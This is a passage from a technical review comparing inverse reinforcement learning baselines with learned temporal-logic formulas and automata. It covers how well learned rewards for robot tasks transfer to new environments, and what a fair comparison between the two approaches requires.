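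Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) also used handwritten formulas in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*. They used the formulas to rank demonstrations and learn a reward for robot arms, and needed only five demonstrations per task. They took the IRL figures, of 16 to 100 demonstrations, from other papers. The targets moved at random in every episode, in both training and testing, and Puranic and colleagues leave generalisation to new tasks for future work.

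Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023), in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred formulas from traces. They generated 1,000 good and 1,000 bad traces for each formula on a random 10-by-10 grid, though their slower methods used only some of them. They then computed a policy for each learned formula and measured how far its results fell short of the true formula's. The average shortfall was 0.031 or 0.037, depending on the method, compared with 0.112 for an older formula learner. They conclude that their approach "generalizes better", but they ran the policies on the same grid that they used to generate the traces and did not compare them with a learned reward.

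Like Memarian and colleagues, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) combined an automaton with IRL. Their method, described in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers an automaton from expert demonstrations and then learns separate reward weights for each of its states. They tested it in the office grid. When the agent only had to reach one place, their method and two standard IRL methods all succeeded. On four tasks with several stages, such as fetching coffee before going to the office, only their method did. The standard methods failed even though the office had not changed. An IRL method without memory will fail at such tasks in any environment, so its failure in a new one is not evidence about transfer.

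*WFA-IRL* (Wang and Atanasov, 2021) uses a weighted automaton, which scores each sequence of events instead of accepting or rejecting it. The learner receives successful and unsuccessful demonstrations from several layouts, then fits a cost function on top of the automaton. Wang and Atanasov report that the learned costs generalise to new settings in several small grid environments. This is evidence for the combination of automaton and costs, and learning from several layouts probably helped.

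*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a whole reward machine, including its numerical rewards, from expert behaviour. Its method compared favourably with one that also has memory but learns only yes-or-no rewards. The comparison would be worth repeating on a changed map, where wrong reward values could do more harm.

### What a fair reward baseline needs

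A comparison should give the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method the same labels as the formula learner, because a reward defined on raw coordinates transfers as badly as a formula defined on them. People supply the formula learner's labels, so a test that withholds them from the IRL method mostly measures the value of the labels.

The learned reward also needs the same memory. In the mug task, each step has one of four labels (*desk*, *mug*, *wet* or none), and the robot either has the mug or doesn't. A reward function over these combinations has only eight values to learn. It could give 1 for being at the desk with the mug, a negative reward for a wet floor and 0 for everything else. The same function would apply in any office with the same labels.

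Finally, the method should be built for transfer. The standard choice is Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL with a state-only reward. In their changed maze, a policy trained on this reward scored −8.82, close to the −8.45 of one trained on the true reward. Without the state-only restriction, the score was −31.2, slightly worse than a copied policy. On the ant with two disabled legs, the score was 130.3 with the restriction and −41.4 without it. Neither task tests memory, since the agent only had to reach a goal or run forwards.

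#### Adding memory to a state-only reward

To use this method for the mug task, we would treat the robot's tile and its memory together as the state. Fu and colleagues' guarantee still applies if the dynamics meet their condition that a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state.

This condition can fail in an ordinary grid. If the tiles are coloured like a chessboard and the robot has to move at every step, each move takes it to a tile of the other colour, so no chain connects the two colours. The learner could then add 0.9 to the reward on every white tile and subtract 1 on every black tile. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel over an endless run and don't affect the robot's choices. But if a new environment lets the robot stand still, it can stay on a white tile and collect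 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9, which could easily be worth more than delivering the mug.

If the robot can also stand still in the source environment, every tile is linked to its neighbours and the problem disappears. Standing still also links the memory states with and without the mug, because a robot next to the shelf can either stay where it is or step to the shelf and get the mug. So adding memory needn't break the guarantee, but the experimenters would have to check the source environment first.

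#### Newer reward learners

Stronger baselines now exist than a state-only reward learned in one environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) restates the ambiguity of IRL, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce that ambiguity by using more than one source.

Villin and colleagues first collect demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, then choose the dynamics that should reduce their uncertainty most. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and the rate at which the error shrinks doesn't depend on how many source dynamics are available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose informative environments, then ask for kinds of feedback that take little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, the rewards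 learned this way worked better in held-out environments than rewards from uniform teaching.

Another approach is to change what the reward depends on. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) gives the example of two simulated source ants with different pairs of legs disabled and a target ant with yet another pair disabled. The legs move differently in each ant, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso is more likely to transfer. Atomic propositions similarly keep details that are likely to change out of a formula.

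*TW-CRL* (2025) tested a learned reward with new goal positions. In the demonstrations, the goal of a maze was always in one cell. When it could be in any cell, TW-CRL's average return fell by 13%, from 253 to 221. The return of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method, fell by 65%, from 159 to 55. The agents also trained with the new goal positions, so this wasn't a test of replanning from a fixed reward. Still, the results show how much the choice of baseline matters, because a formula that outperforms GAIL might have no advantage over a better reward learner.

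The formula learner and the IRL method should also receive the same information about the task. Memarian and colleagues' automaton learner could ask about wrong sequences, *ILCL* received the task reward, and Chou and colleagues' method usually knew the demonstrator's cost. An IRL method could use any of this information. If only the formula learner gets it, we can't tell whether the formula or the extra information made it do better.

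### How much the fair baseline concedes

Supporters of logical specifications can reasonably reply that a reward function is very close to a reward machine if it takes labels as input and tracks progress. If IRL needs both the labels and the memory to compete, it already uses much of what the logical approach offers.

I find this reply stronger for memory than for labels.

People write the labels by hand for most inferred formulas too, so an IRL method given the same labels receives nothing that the inference worked out. But experimenters who give the baseline the true automaton as its memory do the hardest part of the task for it, because much of the inference consists of working out what to remember.

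A generic memory, such as one bit per label, is a fairer choice because building it requires no knowledge of the task. But it can be larger than necessary. Four labels give 16 combinations, while the automaton for Memarian and colleagues' hardest task has only seven states. Ten labels would give 1,024 combinations. A generic memory can also miss something important, such as a second visit to the same kind of place. Inferring a small and sufficient memory is therefore useful, even if a numerical reward then uses that memory.

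When both methods have the same labels and memory, the remaining difference is that a learned reward gives numbers and a formula gives a yes-or-no test. As in the lava example, a learned penalty may be too small to keep the robot out of puddles on a new map, whereas a formula that bans puddles rules them out on every map. The numbers are more useful when every route is wet, because the robot can then choose the one with the fewest puddles.

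Testing this difference would require comparing three learners on the same new maps: one that plans directly from the inferred automaton, one that learns a state-only reward with that automaton as its memory, and one that learns a state-only reward with a generic memory. Memarian and colleagues came closest, testing versions of the last two that did not restrict the reward to be state-only.
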